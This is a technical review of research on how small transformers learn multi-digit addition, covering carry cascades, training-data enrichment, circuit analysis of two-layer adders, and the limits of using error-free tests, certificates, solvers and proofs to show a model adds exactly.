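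| Test of a million sums | Full-length cascades, 5 digits | Full-length cascades, 10 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45 | 0.00045 |
| Enriched | about 7,300 | about 150 |

If a model made no errors on a ten-digit test enriched with cascades, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for full-length cascades would be about 2.5%. A random test almost certainly contains no full-length cascades, so it can't be used to estimate that limit. Quirke and colleagues also built edge cases by hand and kept them out of training, but the failure counts don't show how the models did on those cases.

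The failure rates of the 14-digit and 15-digit models don't match a strict lookahead either. On random 14-digit sums, a lookahead of 4 would cause about 450 failures per million and a lookahead of 5 about 40, while the model made 199. On 15-digit sums, lookaheads of 5 and 6 would cause about 45 and 4, while the model made 10. Sorting the failures by cascade length would show whether they came from long cascades or were other errors.

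### More cascades or another layer

In their earlier work on the one-layer model, Quirke and Barez suggested targeted training data and changes to the architecture as possible remedies for its failures. They had already added cascades to the data, but probably not many. They classified 61% of cases as Base Add, 33% as Use Carry 1 and 6% as Use Sum 9. These percentages must count answer digits rather than whole questions, since about 95% of random five-digit sums have at least one carry. In random data, the percentages for the five lower answer digits would be about 61%, 36% and 3%, so the added cascades roughly doubled the share of digits that depend on a cascade.

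When Quirke and colleagues later added more cascades to the training data, the one-layer model trained faster but its loss did not fall. A plausible explanation is that the extra examples helped only with cascades of length 1, which the model can learn sooner if it sees them more often. Longer cascades start outside the columns the model reads, so more examples can teach it how often a carry arrives but not which sums have one.

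But the loss is a poor measure here because it depends on the data as well as the model. An adder with a lookahead of 2 can't always determine the carry. If it assigned the best possible probabilities in those cases, its average loss per digit would be about 0.003 on random five-digit sums and about 0.04 on the enriched mixture. Quirke and Barez report a final loss of 0.009 for their five-digit model, and the later one-layer model ended at 0.094.

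Quirke and colleagues don't state which data they used to measure the loss after adding cascades. If they used the enriched training data, an unchanged loss could mean the model had improved. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that making rare cases more frequent lowered the loss. Both statements could be true if the extra cases helped only the deeper models, but the paper gives no figures to show this.

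The evidence that a second layer helps is much clearer, since adding one lowered the loss, which adding heads to a single layer had not done. A second layer was not enough by itself, because each layer also needed three heads.

Satariyan and colleagues also found that balanced data could not make up for an unsuitable input format. Their six-layer model got 1% of products right when the digits were written without spaces and 89% when a space token separated them. The spaces add no information about the numbers, but they give the model a separate position to work out each digit. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because 89% was the best of three runs with spaces, and there was only one run without them.

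For addition, one important comparison is missing:

| Model | Random data only | Enriched data |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, three heads | No failure count | 12,621 per million |
| Two layers, three heads each | No result | 0 per million |

The results show that the second layer matters when the data is enriched, but not whether a two-layer model needs enriched data. With five digits, it might not, because a training run of 15,000 batches of 64 random sums contains about 43 full-length cascades and nearly 900 cascades of length 3 or more.

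Ten-digit sums would make a better test, because the expected number of cascades of length 7 or more in 40,000 random batches is only 0.35. If a two-layer model trained on this data still got such cascades right, it would have learned a method that works beyond the lengths it had seen. If it failed, that would suggest both the second layer and the extra cascades are necessary. Some success seems possible, since the six-layer model that Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on random sums got 80% of very long cascades right with the highest digit first.

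Even the enriched data contains few full-length cascades when the numbers are long enough. The 15-digit model saw about 5.1 million training sums, and by the formula above, only about 16 of them would have had a full-length cascade.

### How the number base changes the data needed

More random data can be enough if carries don't usually travel far. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) tested how the spread of carries affects the amount of data a transformer needs. The task was one step of the Collatz map, which replaces n with n/2 if n is even and with 3n + 1 if n is odd. The model read and wrote the numbers in different bases.

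Computing 3n + 1 also produces carries, although it is not addition of two numbers. The carry out of a digit d is ⌊(3d + c) / b⌋, where b is the base and c is the incoming carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2. For the digit 5, the possible totals are 15, 16 and 17. In base 6, all three produce a carry of 2, so the incoming carry makes no difference. In base 8, 15 produces a carry of 1, while 16 and 17 produce 2, so the outgoing carry depends on the incoming one, somewhat as it does in a column that sums to nine in decimal addition.

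Gomezjurado Gonzalez measured this effect as the largest change that an incoming carry makes to the probabilities of the outgoing carry. The measure is zero in bases divisible by 3 and 1/b in the other bases tested. For ordinary decimal addition it would be 0.10, the chance that a column's two digits sum to nine.

The next table shows how many training integers the model needed in each base to get 90% of new inputs right, in two runs. The integers were drawn at random from 1 to 200,000.

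| Base | Carry measure | Digits in 200,000 | Training integers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 5 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 6 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

The model needed about 15 times as many integers in base 8 as in base 6, although numbers are longer in base 6. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that the bases with a measure of zero would need less data. A second experiment used 5n + 1 to rule out some other advantage of multiples of 3. Bases 10 and 20 then needed less data, and base 6 needed about 10,000 integers. The carry measure doesn't fully explain the differences between bases, since base 6 needed far fewer integers in the first experiment than bases 12 and 24, which also have a measure of zero.

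When the model had slightly too little data, its accuracy on odd numbers in bases 8 and 16 fell as the longest possible chain of carries grew. With enough integers, it reached almost perfect accuracy in every base without enrichment. But a quarter of the digits in base 8 can pass on a change in the incoming carry, so a few thousand random integers already include long chains. Random ten-digit decimal sums contain so few long cascades that a realistic increase in data would add almost none.

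### A temporary supply of long carries

Extra cascades can also help a model learn at all. Zarechnev found that very small adders often memorised their training data but never learned to solve new sums. With 30% carry-heavy examples, only about one in ten random starting points led to a successful 75-parameter model. The program removed these examples once the model got more than 90% of individual tokens right. When they made up a larger share of the data, this rule caused a loop in which accuracy fell, the examples returned, accuracy recovered and the program removed them again.

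Zarechnev then started with 80% carry-heavy examples and reduced their share on a fixed schedule. A 74-parameter model succeeded from all three starting points tried, which is the basis for the reported rise in the success rate from about 10% to 100%.

The change in success rate is large, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The share of carry-heavy examples, the rule for removing them and the number of parameters all changed, so the result doesn't show how much the extra carries alone helped. Zarechnev lists one successful starting point for each of the later models, with 67 and 57 parameters, and gives no success rate. The project page describes the write-up as a weekend project and not a real scientific paper.

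These models write the units first, so they don't need a long lookahead, but they still have to learn what to do when a column sums to 9 and receives a carry. This happens in only about 5% of columns in random sums. Carry-heavy examples give the models much more practice with that case.

Removing the extra examples before training ends may also limit any loss of accuracy on ordinary sums. For the 57-parameter model, their share fell to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000, and training continued for another 15,000 steps without them. The finished model had a perfect AdderBoard score, with no sign of such a loss.

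## How the repaired models resolve a cascade

The accurate two-layer models output the highest digit first, so they must compute whether a carry will reach the top column before they output anything. Quirke and colleagues examined these models part by part and derived an algorithm that can follow a carry through any number of columns that sum to nine.

### The three-valued rule

Each column first gets a state K, which depends only on its own two digits:

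Kᵢ = 1 if tᵢ ≥ 10

Kᵢ = U if tᵢ = 9

Kᵢ = 0 if tᵢ ≤ 8

A second rule combines the state of a column with that of the column to its right. It keeps the higher column's state unless that is U, in which case it takes the lower one's:

x ∘ y = x if x is 0 or 1

x ∘ y = y if x is U

The carry out of column i is then

cᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ ∘ Kᵢ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ K₀

If a U remains after the units column, it counts as 0 because no carry enters that column. The answer digit is (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10, as in ordinary addition. Quirke and colleagues call the state ST, the combining rule TriAdd and the resolved value SV.

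In 555 + 448, the units sum to 13 and the other two columns to 9:

| Carry out of | States, highest column first | Result | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 0 (units) | 1 | 1 | Tens digit: 9 + 1 gives 0 |
| Column 1 (tens) | U, 1 | 1 | Hundreds digit: 9 + 1 gives 0 |
| Column 2 (hundreds) | U, U, 1 | 1 | Thousands digit: 1 |

With the 3 from the units, the answer is 1003. In 555 + 444, all three states are U, so no carry starts and the answer is 0999.

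The rule gives the same result however you group the columns. In 555 + 448, you can combine the hundreds and tens first (U ∘ U = U) and then bring in the units (U ∘ 1 = 1). This suits a transformer, which reads the higher digits of each number first. A formula in an earlier version of the paper turned two nine-columns into a definite 0. It works from the units upwards, but it loses the carry in this example if you start with the two higher columns.

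The one-layer model that Quirke and Barez studied has only part of this algorithm. Its far head has no third state, so it turns a U two columns away into a 0. The model also has no later step to replace the U with the state of a lower column.

### One five-digit model, node by node

Quirke and colleagues use the word "node" for the work of one attention head or one MLP at one token position. In a two-layer, five-digit model, they found that the answers depend on 36 nodes, compared with 21 in the one-layer model. Some of the 36 classify columns before the model writes its first digit:

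| Token the model has just read | Column it classifies | Answer digits that use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit of the second number | 2 | Ten-thousands and above |
| Tens digit of the second number | 1 | Thousands and above |
| Units digit of the second number | 0 | Hundreds and above |
| Equals sign | 3 and 4 | Leading digit |

The model uses the states it stores while reading the second number only for answer digits at least two columns further left. It calculates the carry from the column immediately to the right when it writes the digit. For the hundreds digit, for example, it calculates then whether the tens column carries by itself, and uses the stored information only when this changes the result, which happens when the tens sum to 9 and the units carry. Quirke and colleagues think the model learned the direct calculation early in training, because it is right most of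 the time, and the correction later.

The second layer lets the model combine the stored states because its heads can read what the first layer computed at earlier positions.

Classifying the columns first also reduces the precision that the remaining calculation needs, at least in principle. A single layer would have to distinguish 99,999 from 100,000. After classification, a model could count a column in state 1 as +1, a U as 0 and a column in state 0 as −1, and give each column twice the weight of the one to its right. The highest column that isn't a U then outweighs everything below it, so a carry comes out exactly when the total is positive. For five columns the total is a whole number between −31 and 31, which is much easier for an MLP to handle. This method is possible, but there is no evidence that the models use it.

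Quirke and colleagues arrived at their account on the third attempt. They first supposed that the model used the one-layer model's checks, extended to more columns, but this seemed to need more nodes than the model has available before the first answer digit. They then proposed that the model stores each column's full sum, from 0 to 18, and settles every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign. They ruled this out because experiments showed that the model keeps adding each column's digits while it writes the answer. They adjusted the third account until it matched their experiments on this model, so that match is weaker evidence than a match in models they had not used to develop the account.

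### From clusters to interventions

The weakest evidence comes from patterns in the heads' outputs. Quirke and colleagues plotted these outputs for many questions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. For nine combinations of node and answer digit, the points formed clusters that matched the three states. A head that output the whole digit sum could have produced up to 19 clusters, so these heads seem to output little besides the state.

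The plots for two heads could be read as showing either two clusters or three. Both heads read the units column, where a sum of 9 has the same effect as a sum of 8, so a third state would be useless. These exceptions fit the algorithm well. But clusters show only that the information is present, and a later layer might not use it.

Ablation shows which nodes are necessary for correct answers. When Quirke and colleagues removed the head that reads the units column before the equals sign, accuracy fell on the hundreds digit and all higher digits, but not on the tens or units. The algorithm predicts this, since the tens digit gets its carry from a head that acts later. However, removing a head that supplied some other necessary information to the same digits would have the same effect.

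Quirke and colleagues used activation patching to test what the head supplies. They recorded the heads' outputs on some questions and substituted them while the model answered others. The results were consistent with their account for every group of nodes they tested. For example, the head that reads the hundreds column before the equals sign responds to a carry from that column, and the model uses the result for the ten-thousands digit and the leading digit.

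The outcome of a patch can depend heavily on how closely the two problems match, as Satariyan and colleagues showed in their multiplication model. They patched in the internal state from a problem with a different carry but nearly always the same column sum. For one column, the digit changed to the predicted value in 85% to 95% of cases. The rate was only about 10% when they patched in an average over unmatched problems, because that patch also changed the column sum.

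The patches support the first half of the algorithm better than the second. In an earlier version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues claim that a head and its MLP combine the states of the tens and units columns. They found that the head and MLP respond to a carry from the units, and that the hundreds and higher digits use the result. This is consistent with the combining rule but doesn't test that rule in isolation. The paper proposes that the MLPs do the combining but doesn't show how. Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, where patching locates a carry but doesn't reveal how the network computed it.

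In the strongest test of whether the proposed circuit is enough by itself, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of a model's 152 nodes and ablated the rest. The total fits a five-digit model with a sign in front of the answer, which has eight nodes at each of 19 positions. Accuracy was 0.94, or 0.62 under a harsher form of ablation. A random set of 48 nodes scored 0.00.

So the 48 nodes account for most of the performance, though the drop to 0.62 means the other 104 contribute something. The random set is an easy comparison to beat because it would almost certainly omit a node that every sum needs. The same circuit without the nodes that handle long carries would be a harder comparison. The score of 0.94 also doesn't measure performance on cascades specifically. An adder that failed on every cascade of length 2 or more would still score 98.65% on random five-digit sums, so the reduced network could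 have lost the ability to resolve long cascades.

### What the models have in common

Quirke and colleagues base their general claim, that an accurate model computes the three-valued states it needs for its carries, on automated tests of all 27 accurate addition and mixed models. (A mixed model can subtract as well as add.) Their detailed account of what individual nodes do comes from four models that they studied in depth.

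All the addition models compute a state and the last digit of the sum for each column. A node before the equals sign often contributes to several answer digits, but the nodes at each position after the sign contribute to only one.

Different models use different heads for the same calculation, and some use two heads to add a column's digits where others use one. Some also compute a two-valued carry, while others use only the three-valued state. Circuit size varied even between two five-digit models with the same random seed, which used 46 nodes after 15,000 training steps and 37 after 40,000.

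Subtraction has a similar three-way division. When the answer is positive, a column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one and doesn't if it is larger. If the two are equal, it borrows only if the column to its right does. In one mixed model that started with 48 nodes from an addition model, 42 of those nodes still helped with addition after training and 40 helped with this kind of subtraction. Many did both, so the model had adapted much of its addition circuit instead of building a separate one.

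Quirke and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their search removed one node at a time, so it missed nodes that matter only as a group. At large digit counts, they found it hard to locate the source of a carry. Several results come from a single random seed. The published list has only one addition-only model for each length from 7 to 15 digits, which is too few to show how much the circuits vary at those lengths.

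### A second account of two layers

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar division of labour in a different kind of model. Most of these models process the whole question at once and produce all the answer digits in a single pass, rather than from left to right. Kruthoff trained them on 30% of the pairs of numbers whose sum is below 1,000. All six two-layer models reached perfect accuracy, but one-layer models did not.

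In the two-layer models, the first layer adds the digits in each column and sorts the sums into the same three states: 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more. In the second layer, an attention head that Kruthoff calls the "decision head" helps determine which positions receive a carry, and the final MLP adds the 1.

Ablation separates the two jobs. The table shows how often the hundreds digit was right, averaged over the six models:

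| Type of sum | Without the decision head | Without the final MLP |
|---|---|---|
| No carries | 52% | 90% |
| Only the tens column carries, by itself | 100% | 14% |
| A carry from the units passes through a nine in the tens | 100% | 12% |

The wrong digits were off by exactly one. Without the head, the models often added a carry where none was needed, although the results varied a lot between runs. Without the MLP, they usually left out carries that were needed.

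The perfect score in the last row therefore doesn't show that the other parts of the network can trace a cascade. Kruthoff gives no separate score for the matching controls, which have a nine in the tens but no carry from the units, and groups them with the other sums that have no carry.

Kruthoff tested only short cascades. Because every answer is below 1,000, the longest cascade in the three-digit sums has length 1, which even the one-layer model of Quirke and Barez could handle. Kruthoff also trained one model on four-digit sums, where cascades of length 2 are possible but make up only about 0.4% of the dataset, or roughly 200,000 of 50 million sums. Kruthoff reports perfect accuracy but no separate score for these cascades. If the accuracy was exactly 100%, the model got all the length-2 cascades in the test set right, but if it was rounded to the nearest percent, the model could have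 failed on all of them.

The two studies agree, which is good evidence that two-layer models tend to classify columns first and then resolve the carries. Only Quirke and colleagues provide evidence about long cascades.

### Any length, or only the trained one

The three-valued rule works in principle for numbers of any length, but each model that Quirke and colleagues trained handles one fixed number of digits, and they report no tests on longer numbers. The circuit they describe also ties particular columns to particular token positions, so a five-digit model has not been trained to handle a sixth column. Their results show that training can find a version of the algorithm at many lengths, but not that any one model has learned it for all of them.

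Kruthoff's experiments suggest that such models don't work on longer numbers without help. Models that had room for six digits but were trained only on three-digit sums got 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. One of them reached about 20% halfway through training and then fell to 2%, as the attention patterns for the extra columns broke down.

Adding 100 six-digit sums to the 150,150 training examples raised six-digit accuracy to 93%. Kruthoff suspects that so few were enough because the model reused parts it had already developed for three digits. The method worked much less well in models that write one digit at a time, where 500 such sums raised six-digit accuracy only to 59% and made three-digit addition worse.

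Even the 93% score is weak evidence about how the model handles long carries. Only one or two in a hundred random six-digit sums contain a cascade of length 2 or more, so the model could have failed on all of them and still reached that score.

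## What an error-free test can and cannot show

A model that makes no errors on a test could have one or more of these properties:

- **Average accuracy:** it gets most sums right when they come from a particular distribution, such as random pairs of ten-digit numbers.
- **Accuracy on known hard cases:** it gets sums right in every class that testers know to be difficult, such as long cascades.
- **Exactness:** it gets every possible sum right.

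A random test gives good evidence of a model's average accuracy, and a test sorted by cascade length gives evidence of its accuracy on one known kind of hard case. Showing that the model is correct on every input requires either checking them all or a proof.

### When average accuracy is enough

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems that reason should aim for exactness, but they explain why most machine learning does without it. If the mix of inputs is the same in use as in testing, any input too rare to appear in the test will also be rare in use. Average accuracy is also easy to reach. For a simple classifier with d adjustable weights, the error rate falls roughly in proportion to d/n as the number of training examples n grows, whatever the distribution.

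AdderBoard, the leaderboard for very small adders, requires little more than this. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI research agent, reports a 5-parameter adder that got all 10,010 sums right in each of three runs. This is strong evidence of high average accuracy on random ten-digit sums.

The argument fails if the inputs in use differ from the test inputs. An adder with a lookahead of 2 that assumes no carry in doubtful cases gets 99.1% of random four-digit sums right, but it fails on 99% of the pairs of amounts that add up to exactly 100.00.

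Trained networks show similar drops. György and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a network solved simple logic puzzles generated by one method with near-perfect accuracy but did not do well on puzzles generated by another. When György and colleagues trained a model to write out its reasoning, it scored 100% on the kind of puzzle it had trained on and 99.9% on the other kind, which is far better but still not exact.

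Rare errors become likely over a long computation, even if the kind of input doesn't change. An adder with a lookahead of 3 gets 99.69% of random ten-digit sums right. If a program needs 1,000 such sums and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is only about 4%.

Current large language models have much lower error rates, but they still make mistakes on very long sums. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested several models on 220 problems, consisting of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. With up to 32,768 tokens for each answer, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The 40 sums of these lengths had 26,000 columns in total, so GPT-6.1 Sol made about one error per 8,700 columns. Its wrong answers had the same form as its correct ones, so a user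 would have had no warning. The models could write out their working, so these results don't show how well they add when they must answer directly.

György and colleagues consider the objection that ordinary training may eventually all but eliminate such mistakes. The lack of errors on shorter sums gives this objection some support. György and colleagues reply that as people give AI systems more freedom to act, even an unlikely mistake may be unacceptable if it could lead to a catastrophe. The accuracy a system needs therefore depends on how much harm an error could do as well as how often errors occur.

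### Rules that differ only on rare inputs

Random examples are a slow way to establish exactness, even for very simple rules. György and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of m-bit numbers. One accepts the pair if the left number is greater than the right, and the other if it is greater or equal. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ. A learner therefore needs about 2ᵐ random examples to reliably tell which rule produced them.

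Carries pose the same problem. When you add two n-digit numbers a and b, the top column produces a carry if a is greater than 99…9 − b. If a carry enters the units column from outside, the top column also produces one when a equals 99…9 − b. The two rules differ only when every column sums to nine, which happens in one in 10ⁿ random sums.

A teacher who knows the rule can do much better by choosing the examples. For one type of linear classifier with d binary inputs, György and colleagues prove that 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are always enough. But the examples have to suit the learner, and the researchers expect the same small set to work very poorly for a neural network.

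### How one extra gate multiplies the tests needed

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many tests are necessary when the tester can choose them perfectly. They define a certificate as a set of examples with known answers that only a completely correct model can answer without error. Its size depends on the class of models considered, because every wrong model in that class must fail at least one example.

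Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the class contains N wrong models.
2. Suppose no two of them are wrong on the same input.
3. Each test example can then expose at most one of them.
4. A test with fewer than N examples therefore leaves at least one wrong model with a perfect score.

The rest of the proof shows that a slightly larger network allows an enormous number of such models. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis build their circuits from threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. One example circuit takes two n-bit numbers a and b and a proposed sum z, and accepts only if z = a + b.

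Two gates are enough for this. The first outputs 1 if z is too large. The second calculates z − a − b, subtracts a large constant M if the first gate outputs 1, and accepts if the result is at least 0. The result is 0 if z is the correct sum. It is negative if z is too small, and also if z is too large, because M is then subtracted.

A third gate can make the circuit wrong for a single value of a. To detect the value 101, for example, it checks whether

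a₁ − a₂ + a₃ ≥ 2

which is true for 101 and for no other three-bit value. When this gate is on, it adds M back to the result, so the circuit accepts every proposed sum. For all other values of a, nothing changes. There are 2ⁿ possible values of a, so there are 2ⁿ wrong circuits, no two of which share an error. For 33-bit numbers, which have about ten decimal digits, a certificate would need more than 8 billion examples.

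The same construction works for a transformer with one extra attention head in its last layer and six extra numbers in the vector at each position. The head gives a score of 2 to any position where the input differs from a chosen pattern, 1 to any position where it matches, and 0 to positions outside the pattern. It reads only the positions with the highest score, so a single mismatch is enough to keep it switched off. If every position matches, the head switches on and overrides the model's answer. (The proof uses an idealised form of attention that ignores all but the highest scores.)

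These results hold for every function that the smaller network can compute, including some for which a modest number of examples would have been enough before the extra gate or head was added.

### Allowing a few errors

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that accepting a model that is nearly always right helps a tester only if the permitted number of errors grows with the number of possible inputs. If the limit on errors grows only polynomially with input length, the certificate must still be exponentially large. If the limit is a fixed percentage of inputs, a polynomial number of examples is enough, but the model can then be wrong on exponentially many inputs.

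A model guaranteed to be 99% accurate on ten-digit addition can still fail on every pair of numbers with a full-length cascade. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs, so 99% accuracy allows 10¹⁸ wrong answers. Only 45 billion pairs have a full-length cascade, which is less than a ten-millionth of the errors allowed.

The theorems describe the worst case because the class contains every possible setting of the network's weights. Training may never produce a gate that responds to one particular number. But the theorems show why passing a list of known hard cases can't prove that an adder is exact. An adder that failed only when the first number was 4718205336, for example, would almost certainly pass a test sorted by cascade length.

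### Trained models with scattered errors

To see what training produces, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognise correct binary sums. The models had four layers and about 205,000 parameters. During training, they also received the correct sum and carry for each column. For every pair of numbers, the examples included the correct sum and all the wrong sums that differ from it by one bit.

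The researchers accepted a model only when it made no errors on two fixed checks, one of training pairs and one of validation pairs. Each check had 20,000 pairs, except the 8-bit validation check, which had 3,277. They then tested 150 accepted models of each size on a quarter of all possible pairs, which they had kept out of training.

| Bits per number | Held-out examples | Models with errors | Median errors in those models | Fewest examples that expose them all |
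|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models had an error in common, so exposing all of them takes ten examples if we know where the errors are. A random sample would need 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7% of the test set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten.

That number is so high mainly because at least one model made only a single error. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular example, you have to test 95% of all the examples. Finding an error in a model that made five, the median, would still take about 1.4 million random examples.

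The checks had given a reasonable estimate of average accuracy. If a model makes no errors on 20,000 random pairs, the usual confidence limit suggests that it fails on at most about 150 pairs in a million. The worst 10-bit model made 29 errors on 262,144 pairs, which is at most 111 pairs in a million.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis don't sort the errors by carries. The closest they come is counting the errors that involve either a correct sum or a wrong sum with a change in one of its top three bits. At 10 bits, such cases made up a third of the test set but accounted for 65 of the 72 distinct errors. At 12 bits, they accounted for 80% of the errors.

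Long carries matter most in the high bits, so they may have contributed. But some of this concentration is to be expected wherever the fault lies. A model that gets any one bit of the sum wrong will tend to reject the correct sum as well as accept a wrong one, and all correct sums belong to the group.

No model can have failed on every full-length cascade, because even the worst models made too few errors. Full-length cascades are far more common in binary than in decimal, and the held-out pairs should include about 128 of them at 10 bits and 512 at 12 bits. The worst models made 29 errors at 10 bits and 292 at 12 bits.

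The experiment is also limited to three sizes, so it can't show how the number of examples needed grows with length, as Back de Luca and Fountoulakis acknowledge. Another limit is that the models judge proposed sums instead of writing their own. A model that accepts the correct sum for a pair of numbers may also accept a wrong one, whereas a single test of a model that writes the sum checks every digit of its answer.

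### A hard case that the testers did not know about

A list of hard cases is useful only if it contains the cases on which the model fails. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), the last of whom also led the work on the two-layer adders, found a simple failure that their random test had missed. They studied Transformer Programs, which are transformers whose parts are restricted so that researchers can convert the trained network into readable Python code.

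One program had to replace each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. It got every list in a random test right. A solver, which is software that searches for inputs that violate a given rule, then found that the program failed on a list of seven 4s, writing seven 6s instead of seven 7s.

The code showed that the program had counted seven 4s correctly but could not output 7, because its possible answers came from the training data, which included no list with seven equal values. Only one in 46,656 random lists of length seven has all its values equal, so random data can miss these lists as easily as it can miss long cascades.

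Lee, Oozeer and Quirke then tested a model with the same design but a different random seed on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven values. It was wrong on 42. A random sample of 2,000 of these lists would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. Six of the errors were on lists of seven equal values. The other 36 were on lists in which a value occurred six times, even though this model could answer 6, so the missing answer explained only some of its errors.

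The researchers added lists with high counts to the training data and trained five new models. All five got every one of the 335,922 lists right. This shows that the models are exact for lists of up to seven values, but it doesn't show whether they are exact for longer ones.

The same approach failed for sorting. Models trained on ordinary data got an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible lists wrong. Adding lists with many equal values fixed the errors on lists of six equal values in all five models, but the average rose to 48 errors. A test of only the known hard cases would have shown an improvement. A later mixture that kept more of the ordinary lists produced one error-free model out of five, after about 30 exploratory training runs.

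### Scores for digits and for whole answers

Addition was the hardest of the nine tasks that Lee, Oozeer and Quirke studied, although the numbers had only one or two digits. Token accuracy is the share of output tokens that are correct, and here it includes the filler after short answers. Sequence accuracy is the share of answers in which every scored token is correct, so it is close to exact-match accuracy.

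| Addition model | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with the original training | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| More pairs of two-digit numbers | Not given | 58.48% |
| Final training method | 94.09% | 76.30% |

The gains can't all be due to the different mix of number lengths. The researchers also requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000 and enlarged part of the model, and the final version had more attention heads. It still answered 19 + 22 with 31 instead of 41, although that sum has no cascade, only an ordinary carry from the units to the tens.

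An appendix compares three training methods on data with balanced carry counts. The standard method averaged 91.61% token accuracy over five random seeds. Giving matching position labels to digits in the same column lowered this to 90.87%, while a method that included longer training and more data raised it to 93.03%. The comparison has no matching model trained on unbalanced data, so it doesn't show whether balancing the carries helped.

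### What circuit analysis adds

Analysing a network's circuit can reveal failures that no one has tested for. For instance, the rule that Quirke and Barez found in their one-layer adder can be used to make a prediction about every cascade. But the prediction is only as reliable as the account of the circuit, which may omit parts of the network. In the two-layer adder, for example, accuracy fell when Quirke and colleagues removed the nodes outside their proposed circuit.

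In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) searched a model the size of GPT-2 for small circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. These circuits were nearly always right, but made errors on inputs that had not been used to find them. For brackets, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was exact. In a much smaller model, Somani replaced some heads with short programs and trained the model to work with them. The model did the task correctly again, but partly through routes that bypassed the programs. A correct account of one component therefore doesn't guarantee that the network depends on it.

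Readable code doesn't solve the problem either. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke had the full Python code of two programs that rank values by how often they occur, each with 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines. They could explain particular errors but could not work out the whole method.

### Accuracy bounds from an explanation

One way to test an explanation of a network is to use it in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most.

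Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. The proof assumes that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover does as much harm as it could. If the model would still give the right answer, the proof counts that input as correct. A good explanation leaves little of the network to these worst-case assumptions, so the proof can guarantee high accuracy without checking every input.

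| Type of proof | Average proven accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of it, best version | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The middle method needs about 4 million times fewer calculations than the full check. It relies on a proof that if the model is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it is right on all the lists built from them. The shortest proofs give much weaker bounds, and some versions could only prove an accuracy of at least 0.0003%. Their bounds are weaker because small unexplained effects add up. Each effect may be harmless in practice, but a proof has to cover the possibility that they all push the answer in the same wrong direction.

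Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this method to compare explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed two accounts of how such networks work, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound on accuracy from either. Their own account gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier accounts had experimental support, which shows that an explanation can seem convincing and still be incomplete.

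*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) comes closer to arithmetic. It studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where the count starts again after the highest number. Wu and colleagues report that their explanation of the MLP lets them bound the error without checking every pair of numbers. But each number in this task is a single token, so there are no columns or carries.

None of these proofs covers ordinary addition, and a similar bound for random sums might reveal little about cascades. A proven accuracy of 95.31% leaves 4.69% of inputs uncertain, and only 3.57% of random ten-digit sums have a cascade of length 2 or more, so the model could fail on all such sums. A bound for a set of cascades would be more useful, and Gross and colleagues note that their method also works for inputs that are not uniformly distributed.

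### Checking every case

The most direct way to show that a model adds exactly is to test it on every input. Five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, so a program that checked a million per second would finish in under three hours. The same program would take about three million years to check ten-digit addition.

A solver can sometimes avoid checking inputs one by one, but it can also be slower than checking them all. For one program that Lee, Oozeer and Quirke studied, the solver took about 100 minutes to rule out errors at one input length and had not finished the next length after eight hours. They ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length instead.

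A complete check also applies only to the version of the model that the tester ran. During training, one addition model reached a sequence accuracy of 90.50% while it could still blend several choices. The Python program extracted from it at the same point had to make a single choice each time and got only 14.16% of answers right.

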